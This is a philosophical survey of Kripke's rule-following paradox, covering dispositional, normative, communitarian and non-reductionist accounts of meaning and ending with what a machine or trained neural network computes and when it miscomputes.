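Warren could accept that Smith means something other than addition by "+", but this is harder to believe if Smith doesn't defend her answers against everything else she knows. Her method makes 19 + 1 come out as 10, because she writes down the 0, drops the carried 1 and copies the other 1. Yet suppose she says 20 after 19 when she counts aloud. Suppose also that when she pushes together two heaps of 19 marbles and counts 38, she crosses out the 28 she had written for 19 + 19. All this is baffling if she means addition without carrying, but it makes sense if she means addition and has a bad habit of not carrying.

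Henry Jackman defends an account that treats dispositions this way. On Verheggen's summary, Jackman thinks Kripke assumed that a dispositional theory must tie each word's meaning to particular dispositions. Jackman instead ties a speaker's meanings to all her dispositions taken together, on the model of radical interpretation, which is working out from scratch what somebody means and believes. He claims that such an account can meet all three of Kripke's objections.

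The disposition to correct oneself seems especially useful because it separates Smith from Wittgenstein's pupil. Smith crosses out her 28, while the pupil looks at 1004 and stands by it. But not every change of answer is a correction. Jones might have replaced a correct 125 with 115 on her tired evening. If we say this wasn't a correction because 115 is wrong, we have used the standard we were trying to explain.

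Berg makes a related point about a speaker who calls distant horses "cows" because she is mistaken about what cows look like, and who takes it back once she learns better. If "cow" had meant "cow or horse" for her, as her earlier dispositions suggest, she would have had no reason to take it back. Berg concludes that the speaker's willingness to accept the correction presupposes that she meant cow all along. Someone who looks at the whole pattern of her dispositions can agree with much of this but count the withdrawal as one of those dispositions, which supports the interpretation that makes sense of it.

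That reply depends on the withdrawal making sense, which means that the speaker had a reason for it, given what she believed. But the sceptic's doubts apply to beliefs as well as words. An interpreter who relies on beliefs and reasons may therefore describe Smith correctly without having explained meaning in terms of dispositions alone. If the normativity condition requires only a difference between correct and incorrect uses, as on Boghossian's modest reading, the whole pattern of Smith's dispositions goes some way towards supplying it. Kripke would still object that a fuller description of what Smith would do doesn't establish what Smith should do.

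Some speakers rely on others to correct them. Berg imagines someone who can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elm", even in good light and a normal state of mind, but insists that they are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. Warren's conditions imply that she means "elm or beech". *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* suggests a way to avoid this conclusion. A speaker has many more beliefs about a word than she could list, including an implicit understanding that she shares a language with others over time and can be mistaken about it. So the pattern may include a readiness to defer to people who know trees. Berg replies that this takes the standard from other speakers and leaves the dispositionalist to explain where they got it.

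Finitude is a problem for whole patterns of dispositions too. Jones's counting, checking and crossing out never reach the numbers where skaddition differs from addition. Jackman regards finitude as Kripke's most serious objection and believes his view can answer it. But even taken together, the dispositions fit both functions equally well, so an interpreter who prefers addition must be using something besides fit.

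### Natural properties and ordinary regularity

David Lewis proposed such a tie-breaker in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He starts from the thought most people have on first hearing of quus, that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding is doing something different, and that nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases. Lewis held that this is correct, but that philosophers can use it only if they can say what makes some cases really alike.

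For this he used a ranking of properties by how natural they are. Unit charge, a basic quantity in physics, is perfectly natural. Green is less natural, and grue even less so. Addition isn't perfectly natural either, but "quadding is worse by a disjunction" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia), meaning that its definition needs an extra "or". When a speaker's use and dispositions fit several candidates, her word refers to the most natural of them. Jones can therefore mean addition even though her dispositions are finite, because the ranking does not come from her.

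Naturalness doesn't help with Smith if it serves only as a tie-breaker. Her answer of 28 fits addition without carrying but not addition, so the two aren't tied. A defender would have to let naturalness outweigh some misfit between what a speaker says and what she means, and specify how much misfit it can outweigh.

Boghossian doubts that the naturalness ranking applies to mathematical functions such as addition. Natural properties are the ones that figure in laws of nature and in real similarities between things, and he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both these properties and mathematical functions. Counting the "or"s in a function's definition won't show how natural it is, since the number depends on which words we start with. Merino-Rajme has also argued that Lewis's proposal fails the normativity condition even if it picks out the right function.

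The objection from self-knowledge is that Jones knows straight away that 125 accords with what she means by "+", without listing the functions that fit her past answers and inferring that she meant the most natural one. A defender can reply that naturalness helps to make it true that she means addition, but is not meant to be her evidence for it. That seems right, but it is still unclear why we should take a speaker's word for what she means, as we normally do, if what she means depends on an objective ranking of properties on which her opinion carries no special weight.

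James Shaw keeps the idea of a tie-breaker but drops the ranking, appealing instead to the most regular continuation of good applications. He uses "regular" in its ordinary sense, and he insists that facts about regularity are not facts about meaning, so appealing to them doesn't assume what he has to explain. But he may be assuming it when he starts from "good" applications. If a good application is just a correct one, he still has to explain what makes it correct, and if it is one that speakers accept on reflection, he is relying on their dispositions again.

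Wittgenstein's pupil is an awkward case for Shaw as well. To us, "add 2" is the more regular continuation of what the pupil wrote up to 1000, which suggests that he meant "add 2" and then went wrong, although he denies it. Shaw holds only that regularity is one of the things that bear on meaning, so he can also give the pupil's protests some weight. He would then have to say what decides between regularity and the protests.

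### Sums Jones has already done

Most discussions of dispositional accounts concentrate on sums that Jones has never done. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, argues that the sums she has done are just as much of a problem. Let x grus y be x + y in the past and 5 from now on. People may have worked out 68 + 57 many times and always said 125, but those answers fit grus as well as plus, so the sceptic can tell Jones that this time she should say 5. Kripke himself noted in a footnote that the sceptical argument can in principle do without unconsidered cases.

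Guardo then supposes that people have answered every possible addition problem, and so have acted on every disposition relevant to a dispositional account of "+". Their answers still wouldn't distinguish plus from grus. He infers that the dispositions behind the answers don't either, unless each disposition specifies a time. Dispositionalists then have two options, and he thinks both fail. If Jones is just disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57, the disposition lacks the structure to settle what she should say on each separate occasion. If she is instead disposed now to answer 125 when asked on her fiftieth birthday, then some state of hers refers to that day, and the sceptic can ask what makes it refer to her birthday rather than her wedding day.

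Neither half of the dilemma seems decisive. Jones's past answers leave open what she would say today, but her present disposition settles it. She would say 125, and someone who meant grus would presumably say 5. A disposition can also involve a time without referring to it. Fresh glue gives way if someone pulls on it now and would hold if someone pulled tomorrow, though nothing in the glue refers to tomorrow. Guardo's example is more troubling when dispositions change. Suppose Jones wakes up one day disposed to say 5. She may have started to make a mistake or to mean something else, and her new disposition is the same in both cases. The error objection therefore applies even to sums she has done a hundred times.

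Guardo (2025), in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, proposes a very different dispositional view. He accepts the sceptic's conclusion that there is no such thing as intending something by a word, and that no standards of correctness govern the use of words. But he denies that this makes communication impossible. He thinks we should understand meaning as agreement between speakers' dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, as the stability of her own. On this view, Smith's 28 differs from other people's answers but isn't incorrect. Kripke's three objections all depend on there being a standard for a dispositional account to capture, so Guardo's view avoids them by giving up the standard.

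The other proposals try to keep it, with these results:

| Repair | Finitude | Error | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended dispositions (Blackburn) | No: Jones would need a different brain | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Composite dispositions and normal conditions (Warren) | Partly: she can do each step, but the steps also fit skaddition | Occasional slips, but not Smith's standing habit | No: nothing explains why these dispositions set the standard |
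| Whole patterns (Jackman) | Only with a tie-breaker | Yes, where a speaker's other dispositions tell against the error | Only on a modest reading |
| Natural properties (Lewis) | Yes, if mathematical functions can be more or less natural | Only if naturalness can outweigh misfit | No |
| Ordinary regularity (Shaw) | Yes, if speakers share a sense of what is regular | Partly: it takes the good applications as given | Set aside |

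## Accounts on which a rule is a standard

The repaired dispositional accounts do worst on normativity. How much that matters depends on whether "should" only classifies answers as correct or incorrect, or also prescribes that the speaker give a correct one. The answer key to an arithmetic test shows which answers are right, but the teacher is the one who demands that pupils try to give them.

### From correctness to "ought"

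Philosophers on all sides accept that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. They disagree about whether the first of these statements leads to the second:

1. If a speaker means green by "green", it is correct for her to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
2. If a speaker means green by "green", she ought to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

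The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls this step "the simple argument". Its defenders hold that "correct" is already a normative word, so the second statement only spells out the first.

The second statement can't be right as it stands, because it requires the speaker to call every green thing green, which no one could do. In *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*, Daniel Whiting uses a prohibition instead. If "red" means red, a speaker ought not to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing isn't red. She can always obey this by keeping quiet. He had earlier proposed that she ought to apply a word to a thing only if the word is true of it, but critics noticed that this forbids nothing. It implies that she has no duty to call a ripe red tomato green, but she could still be free to do so.

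Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss accept the first statement and deny that any "ought" follows from it. In their view, "correct" just sorts uses of a word, as "true" and "false" do. Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, quotes a comparison that Glüer and Wikforss draw with tables. If a norm required people to kick every table, whether something was a table would affect what they ought to do. But the "ought" would come from the norm, and we can tell tables from other things without it. Similarly, a speaker who wants to tell the truth or to be understood, or who has promised to be honest, should call only green things green. Without any such desire or duty, she would have no obligation to use "green" correctly, though it would still be correct of leaves and incorrect of tomatoes. Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Against Content Normativity*, make the same point about thoughts,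 calling the link between what a thought is about and when it is correct "normatively innocent".

Whiting replies that the semantic "ought" is real but that other considerations can outweigh it. If calling a blue thing red were the only way to save her children's lives, a speaker should do it, just as she should break a promise to save them. Hattiangadi answers with a case in which no other consideration outweighs the "ought", but neither the speaker nor her audience cares whether what she says is true. A genuine duty doesn't lapse because nobody feels like keeping it, yet the speaker seems to have no duty here. Whiting insists that she still violates a semantic obligation, though not a serious one.

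Suppose a man jokes to a friend that his grandfather rode a green horse. What he says is false, and it is funny only because "green" means green, but he hardly seems to have misused English. Whiting treats the semantic "ought" as a norm against asserting what is untrue, so he could reply that the man isn't asserting anything. But then the critics can say that the norm comes from the practice of assertion, whatever words people use, and not from the meaning of "green".

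Some philosophers look for the norm in a different kind of correctness, which is using a word in keeping with its meaning, whether or not the resulting statement is true. Whiting rejects this view but illustrates it with two cases. Mike sees a female fox, takes it for a male cat and calls it a vixen. What he says is true, but only because he is wrong about both the animal and the word. Bekki sees a male cat, takes it for a female fox and calls it a vixen. What she says is false, but she uses the word in keeping with its meaning. The contrast resembles the one between conforming to a rule and following it, but it is not clear that this kind of correctness brings an obligation. If Mike regularly used "vixen" for male cats, we could say that he meant male cat by it, and then he would not be breaking any rule of his own.

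Kripke himself meant a weaker "ought" than many of his readers supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* report that in a 2021 seminar at the City University of New York, which their authors attended, he said he had only a hypothetical "ought" in mind, one that depends on what the person wants or intends. This fits the conditional wording of his book.

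But almost any fact can support an "ought" of this kind. If it is raining and someone wants to stay dry, they should take an umbrella. Verheggen thinks meaning is still a special case. People who don't mind getting wet can ignore the rain, but she argues that anyone who intends to say something meaningful, even a cheat, has to take account of when their words are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that the cases differ, since a speaker may not care about correctness, just as some people don't mind getting wet.

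Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, requires still less. On this account, meaning addition by "+" today doesn't oblige Jones to mean it tomorrow. But because she means addition, we can call her answer of 115 a mistake, when otherwise we could say only that 115 is not the sum. A disposition alone doesn't justify calling anything a mistake. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water, but it makes no mistake when it stays solid in a saturated solution.

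This modest "should" is enough for rule-following, since someone who follows a rule already intends to do what it requires. But the rule still has to divide her responses into right and wrong, and it is harder to explain what makes a particular division the standard for her.

### A child who counts by twos

People sometimes adopt a standard by stating it, as when they agree on the rules of a new card game. A child can't acquire her first language this way, because she would need a language in which to state the rules. Quine drew this conclusion in the 1930s. So the rules of language must be implicit in what speakers do, but Quine warned that calling behaviour rule-governed in this sense might add only "an idle label" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia).

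Ginsborg illustrates the difficulty with a child who can recite the numerals well into the hundreds and has recently learned to count by twos by copying other people. One day she says 42 after 40, although she has never heard that step or doesn't remember hearing it. Someone asks whether she shouldn't have said 43. She is surprised and insists that 42 comes next, but she can't explain why, and she doesn't understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?"

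She has given the right answer but cannot cite any rule for it. Philosophers who regard rules as standards disagree about whether she is following one and about what makes 42 right.

### Agreement with other people

In what he calls the sceptical solution, Kripke answers on Wittgenstein's behalf. He concedes that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition, and asks instead when people may say that she does and why saying so is useful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones may say it of herself if she feels confident about how to go on, and others may say it of her if her answers agree with theirs often enough. Kripke adds that simple cases matter most, and that her wrong answers should not be bizarre. Saying such things is useful because people depend on one another's answers. For example, a customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples" needs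 a grocer who counts as she does.

This works well for Smith, who never carries. She answers 28 where other people answer 38, but they recognise the method she is getting wrong, so they can say that she means addition and has made a mistake.

Kripke concluded that a person considered in isolation can't follow a rule. A Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth can check his use of a word only against his own sense of what is right, so whatever seems right to him is right. Kripke allowed that we might still say Crusoe follows a rule, but we would be applying our community's tests to him.

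Simon Blackburn objected that a community has the same problem as Crusoe. Whatever seems right to all its members is right, because nobody is left to disagree. Their dispositions are also finite, so they fit skaddition just as well as addition. Verheggen adds that if we compare Jones with her neighbours to explain what she means, we still have to explain what they mean.

Whole communities do make mistakes. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 decimal places of π, of which the last 180 were wrong, and mathematicians accepted them until D. F. Ferguson recalculated them in the 1940s. Kripke can allow for this because he did not define the right answer as the one everyone gives, and mathematicians already had methods that could expose the mistake. A harder case is a community of Smiths, who all fail to carry and who check one another's sums without noticing the error. If they ever counted two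 heaps of 19 marbles together and got 38, they could correct themselves. But if nothing they did could reveal the discrepancy, then on Kripke's account none of them could ever be entitled to say that the others were wrong, and it is also hard to see why we should say that they meant addition.

A more serious objection is that the sceptical solution relies on a rule of the kind it is meant to explain. Kripke's conditions for when people may say that Jones means addition are themselves a standard that people can meet or violate. The sceptic can ask what makes this their standard, rather than one that changes next Tuesday. If no fact does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia argues, then claims about what people may say about meaning face the same problem as claims about meaning.

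Other people may say that the child counts by twos once her answers have agreed with theirs often enough, whether or not she can state the rule. Her surprise at the suggestion of 43 matters only as a sign of how she will continue.

### Trainers and trainees

Long before Kripke's book, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars pointed out in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) that if learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, a child would first need another language in which to understand those rules, then another to understand the rules of that one, and so on without end.

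*Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969) distinguishes rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how something ought to be. For instance, a clock's chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. The chimes can't understand or obey this rule, but whoever looks after the clock can, and ought to make sure they strike on time.

At first, the child is in much the same position as the clock. Her parents know she ought to say 42 after 40, so they prompt her, praise her when she gets it right and correct her when she gets it wrong. They are following a rule about what to do, while she only conforms to a rule about how children's counting ought to be. She conforms because her parents encouraged responses that fit the pattern and discouraged others, and they did this because of the rule. In time she learns to describe the pattern, criticise her own counting and train other children.

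Sellars thus avoids the regress without treating the rule as a mere regularity, because the rule helps to explain what the child says even before she understands it. He can also distinguish the child from a parrot that a careful trainer has taught to conform in the same way, because only the child is on the way to becoming a trainer herself.

The obvious objection is that her parents were once trainees too, as were their own trainers. If everyone who follows a rule needs a trainer who already follows rules, nobody could have been the first. A gradual history might solve this, with each generation a little better than the last at noticing and correcting mistakes. But parents have corrected children's counting only up to some finite number, so the sceptic can still ask what makes the parents' rule "add 2" rather than the stepped rule that came naturally to Wittgenstein's pupil. The distinction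 between trainers and trainees can't answer him, because it takes the trainers' rule for granted. An answer would have to come from Sellars's wider theory, on which a word's meaning is its role in the language.

### Norms implicit in practice

Robert Brandom, who drew heavily on Sellars, tried to explain in *Making It Explicit* (1994) how a norm can be implicit in what people do. He argues that norms can't all be explicit rules, or the regress of interpretations would never end. At some point people must be able to apply a rule correctly without consulting another.

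He also argues that norms can't just be regularities. The child's counting up to 40 fits countless regularities, including some that continue with 43. We can call 43 irregular only after choosing one regularity as the one that matters, and nothing in the counting determines which one that is.

Brandom therefore looks at how people treat what others do. He imagines a community without language whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf of the right kind. The others beat anyone who enters without one, and so treat the entry as wrong. He then applies his own argument to the beatings. If treating an entry as wrong were only a disposition to beat people, it would be one more regularity, which could continue in many ways. The others may also beat someone who did show the right leaf. So it matters who deserves a beating, which is already a question about norms. Brandom accepts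 this, and holds that we can explain meaning in terms of norms but can't explain norms in terms of anything else.

Brandom's norms for language concern commitment and entitlement. Someone who says that there are twenty marbles in a bag commits herself to there being an even number of them, and having counted them would entitle her to that claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brandom holds that such commitments and entitlements fully capture what a speaker means. He doesn't think the majority determines what is correct, so a whole community can treat something as correct when it isn't.

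The main objection is that Brandom still hasn't shown that each word has only one meaning. If we describe speech without mentioning what it means, it consists of noises that people are entitled or not entitled to make, and more than one interpretation may fit the whole pattern. Brandom can reply that the entitlements cover every possible sum, including those nobody has attempted, which would exclude skaddition. But the sceptic will ask what makes the entitlements cover every sum, since the corrections people have actually made cover only some of them. Brandom leaves this unanswered because he declines to explain norms in other terms.

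On Brandom's account, the child has made a start if she treats counting as something people can get wrong, for instance by protesting when her brother says 43 after 40. She can do that without stating a rule. To have the concept of an even number, though, she would also need to know what follows from calling a number even and what would count against it, which is more than Kripke's community expects of her.

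### A sense that 42 fits

Ginsborg thinks we should take the child's surprise at face value. The child regards 42 as appropriate after what she has already said, and she doesn't base this on any rule. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness primitive. Children show the same attitude when they sort things by colour before they have mastered the word "green". A child may put a green spoon with the other green things, convinced that it belongs there, though she can't yet have in mind the rule of putting all green things together.

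Ginsborg compares the child to a parrot that has learned to say "green" when it sees green things. Even if all the objects in its training were also opaque and inedible, the parrot will still say "green" when it sees a translucent green cup or a green apple. The training didn't determine that response, so the parrot must have a natural tendency to go on from its training in this way. The child has such a tendency too, and it is enough to explain why she says 42. Her sense that 42 is appropriate doesn't explain her answer, because she has that sense only as a result of her natural tendency to say 42. The parrot, as Ginsborg understands it, has the tendency but no sense that its response is appropriate.

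The resulting account of meaning adds one condition to the simple dispositional account. Jones means addition by "+" if she is disposed to give the sum and, each time she does, takes her answer to be appropriate in light of her earlier uses. When she is tired and says 115, she fails to give the answer she is disposed to regard as appropriate. Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make 115 a mistake.

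Being appropriate in this primitive sense is different from being correct by what the speaker means. Suppose Jones has come to mean quaddition without realising it, so that 5 now strikes her as the appropriate answer to 68 + 57. Ginsborg accepts that 5 is correct by what Jones now means, but holds that 125 is still the appropriate continuation of her earlier answers.

On this view, the child grasps and follows the rule "add 2" if she counts by twos reliably and with a sense that each step fits. Ginsborg supports this by considering how children learn. If a child had to grasp the rule before she could count by twos, she couldn't come to grasp it by counting. But if she were only doing what the parrot does, it would be hard to see how counting brought her closer to the rule.

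A second child might be equally sure that 43 comes next. Ginsborg denies that the two children's claims are on a par. We find it obvious that 42 fits and 43 doesn't, and she holds that we are entitled to rely on this without an argument from neutral ground. She takes the same line with a child who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126, 128, 8190, 8192. These are the numbers on either side of 31, 127 and 8191, which are Mersenne primes (primes that are one less than a power of two). Ginsborg says that this child, who may well be a mathematical genius, owes us an explanation, whereas a child who says 10 doesn't. Ginsborg doesn't explain why our reactions should have this authority. She would say that expecting an explanation assumes that a child's answer can be appropriate only because it accords with a rule.

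Smith's case is a bigger problem for Ginsborg. In the 2011 paper, she assumes that a dispositional account can answer the objections from finitude and error, and she adds the sense of appropriateness to deal with normativity. But 28 feels appropriate to Smith every time she gives it, so unless some other repair works, the account still implies that 28 is correct given what she means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Olivia Sultanescu argues more generally that an answer's correctness should not depend on how the speaker sees it, but that the speaker needs some view of the answer to avoid answering arbitrarily. Sultanescu argues that Ginsborg's account provides the speaker's view but does not make correctness independent of it.

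### Following a rule without interpreting it

John McDowell thinks it is a mistake to look for something more basic than following a rule. In his view, the sceptic's argument depends on the assumption that whatever is in Jones's mind needs an interpretation before it can separate right answers from wrong ones. Without that assumption, the regress of interpretations never starts. Someone who understands an order can simply hear what she is being told to do. Her understanding is a fact, but we cannot explain it without mentioning meaning, understanding or rules. Philosophers call this position non-reductionism.

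Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state and called it "desperate". He couldn't see how a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many sums, or how people could know directly that they were in it. Boghossian replied that this shows at most that such states would be strange. To rule them out, Kripke would need an argument that nothing could have these properties, and he doesn't give one.

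Boghossian has since found a different problem, about how a rule could guide anyone. It seems that to count by twos the child must reason from the rule to the case: she is to add two each time, 40 plus two is 42, so she should say 42. But every inference itself requires following a rule, so if following a rule always requires an inference, she can never begin. Crispin Wright raises a related difficulty about the second step. To recognise that the rule applies to a case, a person needs concepts, and for the most basic words these would be the concepts she is meant to acquire by learning the words. Wright concludes that in basic cases nothing guides us.

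According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alexander Miller answers that a person who accepts a rule can apply it without any inference if she has been trained into a practice of following rules of that sort. For Miller, meaning addition by "+" consists in intending to use the sign in accordance with the relevant standard, and it is a primitive fact that this intention concerns addition and not quaddition. He adds that the training almost always succeeds because human beings share certain natural reactions. These shared reactions help explain how so many people come to follow the same rule, but he doesn't claim that they explain what following a rule is.

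Miller can therefore say that the child follows the rule, even though she can't state it, if her training has brought her into the practice. But his account offers no independent test of whether it has. He can say that she differs from the parrot because she intends to count by twos. This is plausible, but someone who wonders whether she is following a rule will also wonder whether she has that intention. Ginsborg sees a further gap in such accounts. What people mean affects what they will say as well as what they should say. If meaning addition is a state quite unlike a disposition, it is unclear why we can rely on people in that state to answer 125.

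McDowell would regard some of these demands for explanation as part of the confusion he wants to remove. Verheggen, also a non-reductionist, thinks there is more to say. Following Donald Davidson, she argues that nobody can have standards of correctness without being aware that they might be mistaken, and that people get this awareness only by communicating with someone else about a world they share. If she is right, it matters that someone asked the child whether she shouldn't have said 43, because exchanges like this are how a child can discover that the way she goes on may differ from the way she should.

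## What a machine is supposed to compute

Jones might answer the sceptic by comparing herself to a machine, a reply Kripke rejected in his book. Anyone can open a mechanical adder and trace how it arrives at 125, so there seems to be no doubt about which function it computes. If her brain works the same way, there should be no doubt about her either. In a 1984 lecture, Kripke developed his reasons for rejecting this reply into an argument that he endorsed himself. Burgess (2016) sets out the argument from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*.

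Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its role, not its material. In the version he mainly discussed, the mind is to the brain as a program is to a computer. Two adding machines can both carry a 1, one by turning a gear and the other by sending an electric pulse. Likewise, a brain would be adding if it ran the right kind of program. Kripke asked what makes it true that a physical object is running one program and not another.

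### An adder that fell from the sky

A small electronic adder uses eight binary digits to handle whole numbers from 0 to 255. Given 200 and 100, it produces 44, because 300 needs a ninth digit, worth 256, which the machine has no room for. Two descriptions of what the machine is supposed to do fit it equally well. If it is supposed to add, 44 is wrong, but if it is supposed to add and then subtract 256 from any total above 255, as programmers often want, 44 is right.

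Making a machine larger raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Kripke explained in the lecture that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them one column at a time from the right, because it only has to store whether to carry a 1. No such machine can multiply numbers of every length, because longer numbers require it to store more. Brains have limited storage too, so no brain can give the product of every pair of numbers. Burgess uses the example of "nultiplication", a counterpart of skaddition that gives the product of two numbers if both are below N and zero otherwise. N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, so no calculation that anyone ever does will show whether a brain or a machine is multiplying or nultiplying.

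Machines also break. Suppose a worn connection in the eight-digit adder loses the carry from the eights column to the sixteens column. The adder still gives 7 for 3 + 4, but it now gives 0 for 8 + 8 and 2 for 9 + 9, which makes it a mechanical version of Smith. The owner will say it is malfunctioning, but someone who wanted a machine that drops that carry would say it now works. Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* that whether an output is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, which is what we were trying to determine.

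Burgess considers it crucial that a machine malfunctions only when considered as an implementation of some program. "This machine is malfunctioning" therefore doesn't describe the machine alone, as "this machine is hot" does. Once somebody has named the program, an engineer can find out by physical measurement whether the machine is departing from it, but the measurements don't reveal which program to name. We rarely notice this because most of the machines we meet had designers who knew what they wanted. Kripke asks us to think instead of a machine that fell from the sky. He thinks the brain is in the same position, unless a god designed it and has told us its purpose.

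Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, reconstructs the argument as a circle. To say which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by setting aside its breakdowns, but we can't identify the breakdowns without already knowing which function it computes. Warren faced the same difficulty when he tried to define the normal conditions for Jones's sums.

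### Ways out of the circle

*Feser on Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), a blogger's reply to Feser, objects that we can inspect a computer's circuits, measure the charges in its memory and calculate what it will do. We could even prove that a certain machine always gives a number larger than its inputs, in which case it can't be quadding. This is a good answer to the original version of quus, because a machine with no circuit for detecting 57 won't produce 5. The blogger adds that if the designer made a mistake, we can find out what the machine really does by inspecting it. But a mistake implies that the machine was supposed to do something else, which the inspection didn't reveal.

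Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, rejects the charge of circularity. He argues that the standard account of physical computation needs only a small and natural amendment to avoid it, even for functions with infinitely many inputs. A defender of the account might try to describe the favourable conditions in purely physical terms. For instance, a manufacturer could, without mentioning addition, promise that an adding chip will behave in a certain way between 0 and 70 °C, at a supply of 4.75 to 5.25 volts, and explain how to chain chips together for longer numbers. We could then say that the chip computes whatever function it would compute under those conditions, with enough chips chained together for the numbers involved.

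The defender can say without circularity what a machine would compute in given conditions, but Kripke can still ask why those conditions set the standard. Suppose the chip starts to drop a carry at 90 °C. Its behaviour at 90 °C is as physical as its behaviour at 20 °C. The manufacturer chose the lower range because the chip adds there, but somebody who found the chip on a beach would have no such reason to prefer that range. Guardo asks why Jones's sober dispositions should count for more than her drugged ones, and the same question applies to the chip's behaviour at different temperatures.

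Burgess wonders how Kripke would reply to a follower of Lewis, who might say that the machine computes the most natural function that roughly fits its behaviour. Burgess compares this to a jeweller's tap, which is enough to split a crystal along one of its own planes, but he admits that he can only respond to the suggestion with disbelief. A further drawback is that, if addition is more natural than addition with 256 taken off, 44 would be a mistake even in a machine whose designers wanted 44.

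### Miscomputation

Philosophers of computing use "miscomputation" for cases where a system computes, but computes the wrong thing. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, describes three devices of the same make, each of which should respond to a pair of low voltages with a low voltage. The first does, the second puts out 9 volts, and the third is so badly broken that it puts out nothing. Only the second miscomputes, because the third is not computing at all.

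Tucker explains this with two accounts. What a system computes is given by the complete mapping from its possible inputs to its outputs, which corresponds to p, and depends only on the system's own structure. What the system should compute depends on things outside it, such as its designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its place in a larger system. The system miscomputes when the two differ. Tucker thinks that if a designer and a user want different things from a device, it may miscompute by one's standard but not the other's.

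For simplicity, Tucker assumes that a system always shows its dispositions when it gets the relevant input. This leaves out the overheated chip and the worn connection, so it doesn't answer Kripke. But it is a reasonable assumption for many trained systems, because their parameters are stored as definite numbers and their inputs are often limited in size. For example, there are 256^50,176 possible X-ray images of 224 by 224 pixels in 256 shades of grey. That number is enormous but finite, and p gives a response to every image. So no equivalent of skaddition can arise from images too big for the system, but the question of which responses are wrong remains open.

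Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that no computation is wrong. A gate with two inputs, each 0 or 5 volts, might give a high output when their total exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 7.5 volts, both inputs must be high, and the gate computes AND. If the threshold drifts down to 2.5 volts, one high input is enough, and the gate computes OR. Dewhurst agrees that the drift is a malfunction, but he thinks the altered gate computes OR perfectly well, because its only rule is the one embodied in its physical structure.

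Dewhurst treats other failures in the same way. Gualtiero Piccinini had listed five ways a computer can go wrong: it can depart from the designer's intentions, from the blueprint, or from what the manufacturer actually built, or it can be badly programmed or incorrectly used. Dewhurst classes most of these as human mistakes and the rest as hardware faults. The distinction is useful in practice, since replacing a gate won't fix a mistake in a program.

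But when Dewhurst says that the altered gate computes correctly, the word "correctly" adds nothing, because if the gate's rule is whatever its structure makes it do, no output could break the rule. Boghossian makes the same complaint about the simple dispositional account, on which nobody can be disposed to make a mistake. Dewhurst doesn't need the word, and in the end he and Tucker agree about the facts. He accepts that the mismatches Tucker describes exist and explain what people call miscomputation, but he wants to reserve "computation" for what the system actually does. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* opposes the underlying idea that malfunction is only a matter of how we describe things. On this view, part of being a telephone is having an intended function, so a telephone's failure is as real as the telephone. But that function comes from somebody's intention, and it is less clear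 what to say about a system whose makers did not decide how it would work.

### Systems that nobody programmed

Wolpert (2025) observes in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that we know from an ordinary computer's construction which physical features correspond to the inputs, the outputs and the steps in between. With a brain, we have to work this out. A trained system falls between the two. Engineers decide what its inputs and outputs are and write the program that trains it, but they don't choose what its intermediate numbers stand for.

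Researchers can look for a simple algorithm in those numbers, but they then face a problem like the one quus raised. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a neural network, a trained system of many simple connected units, whose workings match a circuit M almost perfectly. A second circuit, M*, could differ from M on only one input, where it agrees with the network. We can say that the network runs M and makes one mistake, or that it runs M* and makes none.

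Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, explain why the usual way of finding a mistake fails for trained systems. In ordinary software, somebody wants a certain result, a specification describes it, an algorithm is supposed to achieve it, and programmers turn the algorithm into code. A bug is a mismatch between two of these levels. A trained system consists of a training sample, a training program, and the resulting model. The training program is ordinary software with a specification, but the model has no specification of its own because what it does emerges from the training.

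In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever describe a network that blinks a light when it receives a photograph of a stop sign, and they ask what makes it a stop-sign detector. Its trainers adjusted it until it blinked for most photographs in a pile with stop signs and few in a pile without them. So it responds to some property of photographs, which they call S, that is common in the first pile and rare in the second. S may be a very complicated relation between pixels that no human could grasp. Two networks trained on the same photographs can respond to different properties and sort new photographs differently.

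A few strips of coloured tape on a stop sign, or a change in the pixels too faint for people to see, may keep the light from blinking. Engineers call this a misclassification. Cappelen and Dever reply that it is a misclassification only if the network is a stop-sign detector. If it is a detector of S, the altered photograph lacked S and the light correctly stayed off. They also argue that training gives no good reason to expect S and stop signs to go together in new photographs. That seems too strong, since developers can test a network on photographs kept out of its training, and success is some reason to trust it on others collected in the same way. But such tests give little assurance about signs with tape on them. Nor can any test of what the network does show that it is supposed to detect stop signs rather than S.

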